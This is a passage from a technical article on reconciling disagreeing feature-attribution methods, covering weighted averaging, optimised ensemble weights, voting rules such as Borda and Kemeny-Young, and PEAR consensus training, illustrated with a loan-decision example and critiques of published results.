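In an experiment, uncertainty can be a reason to look more closely, so $\varepsilon$ is usually positive. Mahlau and Nolde make it negative because they regard a pixel as important when all the methods score it highly, and they prefer −0.5. With that setting, income in the loan example gets 0.08 and account age 0.13. The rule suits image maps in which a high score means importance, but it has the opposite effect on negative scores. Debt goes from −0.32 to −0.37 and late payments from −0.22 to −0.28, so disagreement between the methods makes them look *more*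 important. A bank would have to apply the penalty to the size of each score and then restore the sign.

### Borrowing from similar cases

All of these schemes treat the methods as equally reliable. AGREE, which Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, designed for conflicts like the loan officer's, gives more weight to methods that match the others on similar cases. It first converts each method's scores to ranks. To compare methods $A$ and $B$ on a case $q$, it finds the nearest cases $c_i$ according to $A$'s ranks and checks whether they are also close according to $B$'s:

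$$\mathrm{Align}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i\big(1-D_A(q,c_i)\big)\,s_B(q,c_i)}{\sum_i\big(1-D_A(q,c_i)\big)},\qquad s_B(q,c_i)=1-\frac{D_B(q,c_i)-D_B^{\min}}{D_B^{\max}-D_B^{\min}}$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances between different cases' ranks under methods A and B, respectively. The alignment is close to 1 if the applicants whose LIME explanations are most similar to this applicant's also have the most similar SHAP explanations. Each method's weight is its average alignment with the others, in both directions, and the aggregate is meant to be the weighted mean of the ranks.

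Neighbourhoods have a practical advantage over top-$k$ lists. On a text dataset with 500 features, feature agreement between methods was often too close to zero to be a good basis for weights, while alignment stayed higher. However, AGREE relies on the assumption that a method deserves more trust when it matches the others. Closely related methods can share errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence, and two of the five methods that Pirie and colleagues combined were versions of SHAP.

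The published formula for the weighted mean also contains a mistake. It multiplies each method's ranks by the sum of *all* the weights and then divides by that sum, so the weights cancel and leave the plain mean. But the reported results differ from those of the plain mean, so the code presumably gives each method its own weight.

Bhatt and colleagues instead explain a prediction by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. This lowered average sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. They report no faithfulness scores for this method, but such scores would be useful because the explanation comes entirely from predictions for other people. If the model treats an applicant differently from similar applicants, the average will hide that.

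### Finding the best weights for each prediction

Decker and colleagues calculate new weights for every prediction by minimising a chosen error measure. Their procedure works for any measure of the form

$$Q(\Phi)=\mathbb E\,\|A\Phi-b\|^2$$

where $A$ is a random matrix that combines some of the scores and $b$ is the value that the combination should have. For infidelity, $A\Phi$ is the sum of the scores of the altered features, and $b$ is the observed change in the output. The weights $\omega_j$ must not be negative and must add up to 1. The steps are:

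1. Run all $k$ methods on the prediction and rescale their scores.
2. Draw a number of random alterations of the input, and record each method's error $e_j=A\Phi^{(j)}-b$ on each of them.
3. Average the products $e_i^{\top}e_j$ over the alterations to fill a $k\times k$ matrix $H$.
4. Find the allowed weights that minimise $\omega^{\top}H\omega$.
5. Add up the attributions with these weights.

Because the weights add up to 1, the aggregate's error on each alteration is $\sum_j\omega_je_j$, and the average squared error is $\omega^{\top}H\omega$. Step 4 is therefore a constrained quadratic program in which every local minimum is also a global one, and standard software solves it quickly.

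The diagonal of $H$ holds each method's own error, and the other entries measure how much two methods err in the same direction. A method can therefore receive weight because its errors offset another's, even if it is not very accurate. In the loan example, the observed effects of resetting the features were 0.30 for income, −0.40 for debt, 0.10 for account age and −0.20 for late payments. M1's scores are above these values for all four features and M2's are below them, so a mixture of the two cancels much of the error. When the scores keep their signs, the best weights are 0.37 for M1, 0.61 for M2 and 0.02 for M3, and the aggregate is (0.30, −0.39, 0.09, −0.21). Its infidelity is less than 0.0001, compared with 0.006 for M2 alone.

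This calculation is unnecessary with only four features, because the four observed effects would themselves be an attribution with zero infidelity. It becomes useful for a photograph with 50,000 pixels. Decker and colleagues use 50 alterations per image, far too few to work out a score for every pixel but perhaps enough to set seven weights.

Of the three versions tested, one minimises infidelity, one minimises average sensitivity (in squared form), and one minimises the sum of the two. With seven attribution methods on a graphics card, finding the weights took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image for infidelity and 7.5 to 37 seconds for sensitivity. Sensitivity presumably takes longer because every method has to explain every altered image.

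The same procedure can combine several settings of one method. Decker and colleagues ran six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and in how strongly they favoured explanations with few non-zero scores. The procedure gave more weight to the versions that favoured such explanations when the object in the photograph was small than when it was large. Combining the settings means users don't have to guess the right one in advance.

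### What an average guarantees

Averaging comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Decker and colleagues state as their Theorem 4.2. To derive it, write $e=\sum_j\omega_je_j$ for the aggregate's error on one alteration and split each method's error into $e$ and its difference from $e$:

$$\sum_j\omega_j\|e_j\|^2=\|e\|^2+2e^{\top}\sum_j\omega_j(e_j-e)+\sum_j\omega_j\|e_j-e\|^2$$

The middle term is zero, because the weights add up to 1 and $e$ is the weighted average of the $e_j$. In the last term, $b$ cancels, so $e_j-e=A(\Phi^{(j)}-\Phi^{\omega})$, where $\Phi^{\omega}$ is the aggregate. Averaging over the alterations and rearranging gives

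$$Q(\Phi^{\omega})=\sum_j\omega_jQ(\Phi^{(j)})-\mathbb E\sum_j\omega_j\big\|A(\Phi^{(j)}-\Phi^{\omega})\big\|^2$$

The aggregate's error equals the weighted average error of the methods minus their diversity, which measures how far their attributions lie from the aggregate. Diversity cannot be negative, so the aggregate's error never exceeds that weighted average. The result applies a known identity for averaged predictions to attributions. Rieger and Hansen had already derived it for equal weights, with error measured as the squared distance to a true attribution.

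For average sensitivity, each method has its own target $b$, which is its attribution of the altered input. The same algebra works if $e_j$ is the change in method $j$'s scores when the input is altered. Averaging then reduces sensitivity to the extent that the methods' scores change in different ways.

The income scores of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10 show how much the guarantee is worth. Suppose first that the true score is 0.30, and then that it is 0.50:

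| Squared error for income | True score 0.30 | True score 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| M2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| M3 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of the three | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Diversity | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the three scores | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In both cases the mean has a much lower error than the methods have on average. But if the true score is 0.50, M1 is exactly right and averaging introduces an error. The theorem compares the aggregate's error with the methods' average error, not with the best method's, and the bank would prefer the best method if it could identify it.

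An equal-weight mean beats the best method only if the diversity is larger than the gap between the average error and the best method's error. This requires some methods to score too high and others too low. For two methods and one feature, the true score must lie in the middle half of the interval between their scores. The mean of M1 and M3's income scores is 0.20, which beats both if the true score is between 0.05 and 0.35. Over all four features and the four resets, the three-way mean has an infidelity of 0.0068, far below the three methods' average of 0.033 but slightly above M2's 0.0063.

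Bhatt and colleagues prove two similar results with the same limit, though their text claims more. Their Proposition 1 covers the average sensitivity $\mu_A$ of a weighted mean of two methods:

$$\mu_A\big(w\Phi^{(1)}+(1-w)\Phi^{(2)}\big)\le w\,\mu_A(\Phi^{(1)})+(1-w)\,\mu_A(\Phi^{(2)})$$

They conclude that the combination is no more sensitive than any of the methods alone. That does not follow, because the right-hand side is an average, which cannot be smaller than the lower of the two sensitivities. If a small change to the input raises the income score by 0.05 under one method and by 0.25 under another, their mean rises by 0.15, three times as much as the score under the first method.

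The mean is no farther from the optimal attribution than the methods are on average (Proposition 4). Bhatt and colleagues take this to mean that aggregating does better than using one method alone. If the true income score is 0.50, the three methods' distances from it are 0, 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.30. The mean of their scores is 0.20, which is also 0.30 from the true score. Averaging the scores therefore does no better here than the methods do on average, because no errors lie on opposite sides of the true score. Squared error still falls from 0.15 to 0.09, but only because squaring penalises large misses more heavily.

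Optimised weights have a stronger guarantee. The allowed weights include giving everything to one method, so the best combination is at least as good as the best single method on the alterations used to find it. It may do worse on new ones. Decker and colleagues limit this risk in their Theorem 4.3, which says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$Q(\Phi^{\hat\omega})-\min_{\omega}Q(\Phi^{\omega})\le C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

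where $\hat\omega$ are the weights found from $m$ alterations. The gap shrinks as $m$ grows, but the bound is very loose. According to the proof, $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any method can make. With seven methods, 50 alterations and 95% confidence, the bound is almost four times that largest error, although the gap can never exceed the largest error itself. It would take more than 770 alterations for the bound to rule anything out. At the sample size that Decker and colleagues use, the case for optimised weights therefore depends on their experiments.

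### Whether the average beats the best method

Rieger and Hansen tested the plain mean on five networks that classify photographs. They averaged five methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from a network's convolutional layers) and Guided Backpropagation (a version of the gradient that filters out negative signals). They then divided each image into segments and replaced these with an uninformative baseline, starting with the segments that the attribution scored highest. A higher score means that the model's output fell sooner. The first column below is the average of their five single-method scores:

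| Network | Average method | Best single method | Plain mean | Mean divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The paper says that both schemes beat every single method on every network, but on ResNet50 the plain mean only tied with Guided Backpropagation. On every network, the mean beat the methods' average score by 2.9 to 4.2 points. Its lead over the best method was largest on ResNet101, where the five methods were almost equally good, and disappeared on ResNet50, where one was clearly better than the rest. This score is not a squared error, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the pattern is what the theorem would suggest. Dividing by the spread made almost no difference, as expected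 with such a large $\epsilon$. On two datasets of small greyscale images, both schemes performed only about as well as the best methods.

The plain mean did worse in Decker and colleagues' experiments. They explained 500 photographs per model with seven methods, found the weights from 50 alterations per image, and tested them on 200 new ones. These are their infidelity results, where lower is better, with the seven methods' average added:

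| Model | Average method | Best single method | Plain mean | Weights optimised for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.834 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 3.194 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.509 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.481 | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.416 | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean had better infidelity than the average individual method on all five models, but it never beat the best one. The same was true of faithfulness correlation. On four further datasets, three of them medical, the plain mean again failed to beat the best method's infidelity.

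Averaging helped stability more than faithfulness, so a bank has more reason to use it if it wants steadier explanations. On VGG16, average sensitivity (lower is more stable) was 0.596 for the plain mean, 0.515 for the best single method (Guided Backpropagation) and 0.424 for weights optimised for robustness. The plain mean was less sensitive than the best single method in four of nine comparisons across five models and the four further datasets.

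The optimised weights scored best in all nine comparisons on both infidelity and average sensitivity, but they were optimised for these two measures. In the table above, they reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method. Faithfulness correlation was not optimised directly and remained modest, but it rose from 0.311 for the best single method to 0.372 on DeiT, and from 0.459 to 0.481 on ResNet18.

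Optimising the weights for one property did not reliably improve another. On VGG16, the weights optimised for infidelity had an average sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the plain mean. Decker and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far ResNet18's confidence fell on their scale. The weights optimised for robustness did best, with a fall of 3.36, compared with 3.09 for Guided Backpropagation alone and 2.66 for the weights optimised for infidelity.

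Some of the gain may also come from choosing methods for each image rather than from averaging them. A method's weight often varied between images over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas the "best single method" in the tables is the same for all images. The tables do not compare averaging with using the same 50 alterations to pick a single method for each image. In other tests, Decker and colleagues found that adding a third method to two reduced infidelity from 2.69 to 2.46, and that adding four more reduced it only to 2.43. Mixing gradient methods with methods that alter the input gave an infidelity of 2.76, compared with 2.82 and 2.92 for each kind alone.

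Mahlau and Nolde's results are closer to Rieger and Hansen's. They averaged seven methods for ResNet18 on 2,000 photographs and 2,000 traffic signs. On the photographs, the plain mean had a better insertion score than any single method. Three methods had better deletion scores, but all three did much worse on insertion. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390 on the photographs and from 0.674 to 0.680 on the traffic signs. They had tuned this penalty only on the photographs, so the gain on the traffic signs is better evidence that the penalty helps, though it is under 1%.

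They also added methods to the average one at a time, from best to worst. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the deletion score was best with only two. They still recommend using every available method, because the losses were small and finding the best subset is tedious. Users who explain thousands of predictions from the same model may find the search worthwhile.

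The evidence for AGREE is weaker. Pirie and colleagues used the aggregated scores as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor and checked how well it predicted on eight small datasets. This tests whether the scores help predict the data, not whether they are faithful to the model. When they explained predictions one at a time, AGREE did better than the plain mean of the ranks on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. But it did better than a predictor with no feature weights on only two datasets, and worse on three. Some of the differences are also tiny. The accuracies on the wine dataset are all consistent with a test set of 18 wines, in which case AGREE's lead of 0.83 to 0.78 comes from a single wine. When they averaged the explanations over a whole dataset, AGREE did not significantly improve on the plain mean.

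Xu, Anguita and colleagues reported further evidence against plain averaging in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (April 2026). They applied ten attribution methods to photographs and medical images, then masked the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest. Masking should lower the model's accuracy more when the explanation is better. For ResNet-18 on photographs, accuracy was 0.34 with the best single explanation and 0.37 with the plain average. On images of skin lesions, it was 0.52 and 0.57, respectively. They also trained models on separate parts of the data to make the explanations more independent, but this made no meaningful difference to the combinations.

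Xu and colleagues got better results by filtering the explanations before combining them with voting rules. These rules assume that each method's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, with large departures from it exponentially less likely than small ones. So they kept only the top few explanations, using a statistical test to choose how many to keep for this pattern to hold. Accuracy after masking fell to between 0.30 and 0.32 on the photographs and to 0.48 or 0.49 on the skin lesions, lower than with the best single explanation. They did not report a plain average of the same filtered explanations, so the gain could come from the voting rules or from leaving out the weaker methods.

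## Combining feature rankings by voting rules

A voting rule combines only the order of the features in each attribution, not their scores. This suits the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, who mostly compare order and sign rather than raw scores. Ranks also make rescaling unnecessary. If M1's scores were ten times as large, they would dominate a plain average, but income would still rank first and debt second. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares combining ranks with combining scores on attributions from many fits of a model. How each attribution is rescaled can change a mean of scores but not a mean of ranks.

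Ranks do not remove every problem with units, since recording income in a different unit can still change its place in the plain gradient's ranking. Ranks also omit how far apart the scores are. M1 would give the same ranking if its scores were 0.27, −0.26, 0.24 and −0.23, although the four features would then matter almost equally. Ranking by magnitude discards the sign too, so M3's ranking puts income last without showing that M3 counted it against the applicant.

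### Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny-Young

When a voting rule combines feature rankings, each attribution method is a voter and each feature is a candidate. M1 ranks the features by attribution magnitude in the order income, debt, account age, late payments. M2's order is debt, late payments, income, account age, and M3's is account age, late payments, debt, income.

The Borda count gives each feature one point for every feature ranked below it. With four features, first place earns 3 points and last place earns none. Sorting by total points gives the same order as sorting by mean rank.

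| | M1 | M2 | M3 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Income | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Account age | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Late payments | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Condorcet comparison takes the features two at a time and finds which one most methods rank higher. A feature that beats every other this way is a Condorcet winner. Debt is one, since it beats each of the other three features by two methods to one. The majority preferences among those three form a cycle, even though each method's own ranking is consistent. Income beats account age (M1 and M2), account age beats late payments (M1 and M3), and late payments beat income (M2 and M3). *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls this the Condorcet paradox, and it can occur with three or more candidates.

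The Kemeny-Young rule looks for the whole order that conflicts least with the methods' rankings:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(\pi,\pi_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is method $j$'s ranking and $d$ is the Kendall tau distance, the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this makes the result a centroid, like the mean and the median, but of rankings instead of scores.

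Putting debt first costs three disagreements, one for each feature below it. Any order of the remaining three features has to go against at least one of the majorities in the circle, which costs at least four more. Three orders reach this minimum of 7 disagreements out of 18 comparisons:

- debt, income, account age, late payments
- debt, account age, late payments, income
- debt, late payments, income, account age

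So all three voting rules put debt first, but none gives a reason to prefer a particular order for the other features. Overall agreement is also very low, with a Kendall's W of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) uses Kendall's W as one of its measures of agreement among rankings.

Software that breaks ties would still print a full ranking. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) merges rankings from three models, rather than three attribution methods, by taking each feature's median rank. It breaks ties by average normalised importance, then trains smaller models on the top features. In the loan example, debt and late payments tie with a median rank of 2, and income and account age tie with 3. The average absolute scores are 0.32 for debt, 0.27 for income, 0.22 for late payments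 and 0.20 for account age, so the order would be debt, late payments, income, account age. Applying the same tie-break to the Borda totals gives debt, income, late payments, account age. A bank that kept only the top two features would drop income if it used median ranks and late payments if it used Borda totals. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) raises a related objection to mean ranks, that they order every pair of features and dilute dissenting rankings.

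The circle disappears if we rank the features by signed score, with the strongest push towards approval first. Income then gets 8 Borda points, account age 7, late payments 2 and debt 1. Pairwise majorities give the same order, which conflicts with the three methods in only 2 of the 18 pairwise comparisons. The methods broadly agree about which features helped the applicant and which hurt, but agree much less about which mattered most. The signed ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what counted against the application, since those features appear at the bottom.

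The rules can also pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this problem to an 18th-century argument between Borda and Condorcet. Suppose three of five methods rank income above debt and the other two rank debt above income. The bank then adds monthly repayments as a feature, and every method ranks them directly below debt because the two carry almost the same information. Income still beats each of the other features by three to two, but Borda now gives debt 7 points and income 6. Adding a near-duplicate of debt has moved debt to the top. Merged rankings of correlated features therefore depend on how the data were set up.

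Kemeny-Young would keep income first in this case because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. But *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) reports that near-copies of a candidate can change the Kemeny-Young ranking too. The ranking is also hard to compute. Four features have only 24 possible orders, but the 20 features of German Credit have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Faster approximations exist, but Boehmer and colleagues note that even checking whether a given ranking is optimal is hard, whereas a rejected applicant could verify a Borda total much more easily.

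### Weighting methods by several criteria

The plain voting rules give every method one equal vote. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) give more weight to methods that do well on three criteria. They combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Instead of scores, Anchor returns a rule, such as "debt above 20 thousand and more than two late payments", and the model almost always makes the same prediction when the rule holds. To turn the rule into scores, they give each feature 1 minus the share of the dataset that falls in the rule's range for it, so a narrow range gets a high score.

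The first step is to evaluate how each method ranks the features for a given prediction. Faithfulness is the correlation between $1/R_i$, where $R_i$ is the rank of feature $i$, and the size of the change in the output when that feature is reset to its baseline. With the four resets from the loan example, M1 has a faithfulness of 0.48, M2 0.80 and M3 −0.86. M1 and M2 were almost equal when faithfulness was computed from scores, but M1 does much worse here because it ranks income above debt, even though resetting debt had the larger effect.

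Stability is the rank correlation between the explanations a method gives when fitted to the original training data and to a noisy copy. Unlike in sensitivity, the applicant's own data stay the same. To make the noise realistic, Chatterjee and colleagues replace some values with those of similar cases, which they find with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data.

They measure complexity by

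$$\mathrm{NRC}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{R_i}\Big)\log(d+1)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(R)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

where $d$ is the number of features and lower is simpler. This measure has a serious weakness. Any ranking without ties contains each rank from 1 to $d$ exactly once, so the formula gives the same value for every order. M1, M2 and M3 would all score the same, even though their entropies differ. Only ties can separate two explanations of the same prediction, and Anchor probably produces many ties because its rules leave most features out. Chatterjee and colleagues do report correlations of 0.56 to 0.78 with a conventional complexity measure, but they calculated these over explanations from all three methods, so the difference between Anchor and the other two could account for much of the correlation.

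The next step turns the three criteria into one weight per method. One of the two decision rules they prefer is TOPSIS, which puts the criteria on a common scale and notes the best and worst value that any method achieved on each. It then calculates a method's distance $S^{+}$ from the point with all the best values and its distance $S^{-}$ from the point with all the worst, and sets the weight to

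$$C=\frac{S^{-}}{S^{+}+S^{-}}$$

The other rule, EDAS, measures distances from the average instead. All three criteria count equally. With made-up stabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 for M1, M2 and M3, TOPSIS would give them weights of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.10.

Finally, each feature gets a weighted sum of $1/R_i^2$ over the methods, so a first place is worth four times as much as a second. The totals are 1.07 for debt, 0.91 for income, 0.29 for late payments and 0.25 for account age. The weights break the circle by giving M3 almost no influence. The resulting order matches the sizes of the four observed changes, but the bank had already measured these changes to calculate faithfulness, so it could have ranked the features by them directly.

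Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on random forests for three credit datasets (German Credit, a Taiwanese dataset and PAKDD2010), breast cancer and student depression. For each explained case, they ranked the aggregate, LIME, SHAP and Anchor from 1 (best) to 4 on each criterion. These are the average positions with TOPSIS weights, with the aggregate first and the best single method second:

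| Dataset | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.6 / 1.7 (Anchor) | 2.4 / 1.0 (SHAP) | 2.1 / 2.0 (SHAP) |
| Taiwan | 1.8 / 1.5 (Anchor) | 2.9 / 1.0 (SHAP) | 2.2 / 2.2 (Anchor) |
| PAKDD2010 | 1.4 / 1.8 (Anchor) | 2.0 / 1.0 (SHAP) | 3.0 / 1.9 (LIME) |
| Breast cancer | 1.1 / 2.3 (Anchor) | 3.0 / 1.0 (SHAP) | 1.8 / 1.9 (SHAP) |
| Student depression | 2.0 / 1.0 (Anchor) | 3.0 / 1.1 (SHAP) | 2.6 / 2.0 (Anchor) |

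SHAP was more stable than the aggregate in this comparison and in every other one reported. The aggregate did best on complexity, the criterion that mostly reflects ties. On faithfulness, it clearly beat every individual method only on the breast cancer dataset, where its margin over SHAP was small.

The stated goal was only that the aggregate should never be the worst of the four on any criterion. It missed this goal on PAKDD2010, where its faithfulness tied with Anchor's for worst under TOPSIS and was worst outright under EDAS (3.1, against 2.2 for both SHAP and Anchor). In a separate comparison of voting rules on five cases per dataset, weighted Condorcet comparison made the aggregate the most complex explanation on all five datasets. The weighted sum avoided that, but its aggregate had the worst faithfulness on the Taiwanese data.

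Averages over five or ten cases are too noisy to establish small differences. With TOPSIS or EDAS, the aggregate was significantly more faithful than any single method in only one of ten comparisons. Chatterjee and colleagues also report no results for an unweighted vote, so we cannot tell whether the weights help. A bank that cares most about stability would do better with SHAP alone. This would also take less computation, since the aggregate requires as much as running SHAP several times.

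### Penalising conflicts over sign

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, also merge ranks by magnitude, but use the signs to penalise conflict. Their argument against averaging signed scores is that large scores can cancel out. If three methods give a feature scores of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, the mean is zero and the feature looks irrelevant, although every method considers it important. Their aggregate for feature $i$ is a weighted mean of its ranks, multiplied by a penalty:

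$$V_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}r_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}\,(1+\lambda n_i),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\sigma(\Phi^{(j)})}{\sqrt{\big|\overline{\Phi^{(j)}}\big|\,\big|\Phi_i^{(j)}\big|}}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the feature's rank under method $j$, $\sigma(\Phi^{(j)})$ and $\overline{\Phi^{(j)}}$ are the standard deviation and mean of that method's scores, $n_i$ is the number of methods that conflict over the feature's sign, and $\lambda$ is 0.15. The feature with the lowest $V_i$ is the most important. A score close to zero gets a large weight, which pulls the feature towards the low rank that the method gave it.

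Without the penalty, the loan features score 2.28 for debt, 2.94 for account age, 3.11 for income and 3.15 for late payments. Because M3 gives income the opposite sign to the other two methods, the penalty raises income's score by 15% to 3.58, moving it from third place to last. This is bad for a bank officer, because the conflict over income is the most alarming part of the three attributions and few people will look at the bottom of the merged ranking. Resetting income also had the second-largest effect on the model's output.

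The weights also have a technical problem, because the mean in the denominator is taken over signed scores. A method whose positive and negative scores nearly cancel therefore gets very large weights for all its features. In the example, this inflates M3's weights because its mean is the closest to zero.

Vascotto and colleagues combined three methods for neural networks on eight tabular datasets: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass the output, or its difference from a reference output, back through the network layer by layer. They left out LIME, SHAP and the simpler gradient methods because they considered them too unstable. To calculate a robustness score for each case, they made 100 slightly altered copies, discarded those with a different predicted class, and averaged the rank correlations between the original explanation and those of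 the remaining copies.

They then checked whether low robustness goes with unreliable predictions. They trained three networks per dataset and tested how well the score separates cases on which all three predict the same class from cases on which they do not. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give. With altered copies that stay close to the real data, these were the results:

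| Dataset | Ranks with sign penalty | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0.571 | 0.485 |
| Cancer | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| White wine | 0.476 | 0.593 |
| Adult income | 0.702 | 0.670 |
| Bank marketing | 0.667 | 0.388 |
| Home equity loans | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| Ocean | 0.519 | 0.513 |

On the eighth dataset, mushrooms, the networks never disagreed, so the two methods could not be compared. The rank method won on four of the other seven datasets, but only its win on bank marketing was large, and on ocean both methods were close to chance. The merged explanations were not especially stable either. With both kinds of merging, robustness behaved like an average of the three methods' robustness and did not exceed the best of them.

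This evidence is about stability and how hard a case is to classify. Vascotto and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so they give no reason to think that the penalised ranking describes the network better than Integrated Gradients alone.

### What Kemeny-Young assumes about the methods

Voting can be a way to estimate a correct ranking when each vote is a noisy estimate of it, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) describe in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. This gives a bank a reason to combine the feature rankings from different attribution methods by voting. The usual reason for voting, to find a fair compromise between people's preferences, doesn't apply because attribution methods have no preferences.

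Kemeny-Young is the best estimate under a model that goes back to Condorcet. Suppose there is one true order of the features, and each method independently puts each pair in the right order with probability $p>1/2$, starting again if its answers form a circle. As *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) sets out, the probability of a ranking $\pi_j$ is then proportional to $p^{\binom d2-d(\pi_j,\pi)}(1-p)^{d(\pi_j,\pi)}$, where $\pi$ is the true order. Because the methods err independently, their probabilities multiply:

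$$P(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\mid\pi)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{\sum_j d(\pi_j,\pi)}$$

The fraction is below 1, so the most likely true order is the one with the fewest total disagreements, which is the order Kemeny-Young finds.

The model also shows that three votes establish little. If $p$ is 2/3 and all 24 orders are equally likely beforehand, each of the three best orders in the loan example has a probability of only 12%. The probability that debt belongs first is 53%, up from 25% before the votes, but an applicant who saw "debt" at the top of the bank's list would probably think it was much more certain than that.

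Even these numbers depend on assumptions that attribution methods may not meet. There may be no single true order if the methods measure different things. The numbers also assume that all methods are equally accurate and all pairs equally hard to order, although a method is more likely to swap two features of nearly equal importance than the first and the last. The errors must also be independent. If the bank added a second version of M1 that always returned the same ranking, Borda would give debt 8 points, income 7, account age 5 and late payments 4, which would break the tie without adding any information about the model.

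Being a maximum likelihood estimate is little reason on its own to prefer a voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that *every* voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model if the votes need not be independent. Borda is one even with independent votes, under a different noise model from Condorcet's. Choosing between Borda and Kemeny-Young on these grounds requires knowing how attribution methods err.

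Xu and colleagues tried to check this before voting. Their better results came from keeping only explanations that fit the assumed pattern of errors, but they also report what happens when all ten explanations vote. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 after masking the top patches, where lower is better:

| | Photographs | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
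| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Kemeny-Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny-Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Both steps seem to help. Replacing the plain average with Borda accounts for most of the improvement on skin lesions, and filtering accounts for most of it on photographs. The gains do not extend to every measure. On photographs, the best single explanation scored 0.34 on a measure of whether masking changes the predicted class, better than all the filtered votes, which scored between 0.37 and 0.43 (lower is better).

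Because the true ranking is unknown, Xu and colleagues filter explanations by their distance from the merged ranking. Methods that all make the same mistake could therefore pass the filter.

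## Training models so that attribution methods agree

Consensus training changes the model itself, whereas averages and votes only combine its explanations. A bank whose attribution methods conflict, for example, would retrain its network with an added reward for agreement between the methods, then use the retrained network to decide on applications.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as PEAR, short for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. Data scientists usually discover conflicts after training, when they can only choose among the attributions or merge them. PEAR lets the bank decide before training how much accuracy to give up for more agreement. Once the methods agree, the choice between them also matters less. Two loan officers with different software would give the same applicant much the same reasons,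 and always using SHAP would do less harm. Schwarzschild and colleagues think agreement can serve as a sanity check, but they do not claim that it makes a model more interpretable in itself.

Another argument for changing the model instead of smoothing its explanations is faithfulness. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes SmoothGrad and similar techniques as explaining a smoother substitute for the network, which makes the explanation simpler but less faithful to the original network. If training makes the network itself smoother, the attribution describes the network that decided on the loan.

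### The PEAR loss function

Ordinary training minimises a task loss $\ell_{\text{task}}$, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. PEAR also rewards agreement between two attributions $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the same prediction:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the Spearman correlation between the features' ranks by magnitude, and $p$ is the Pearson correlation between the raw scores. The formula in the paper adds the correlations to the loss, so minimising it would reward disagreement. The version above uses the sign that rewards agreement, and the reported results imply that the code does too.

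The settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$ both range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=0$ the network trains for accuracy alone, and higher values give more weight to agreement. The value of $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. Most experiments use $\mu=0.75$, which came from a coarse search, but the best value varied with the dataset and the agreement metric.

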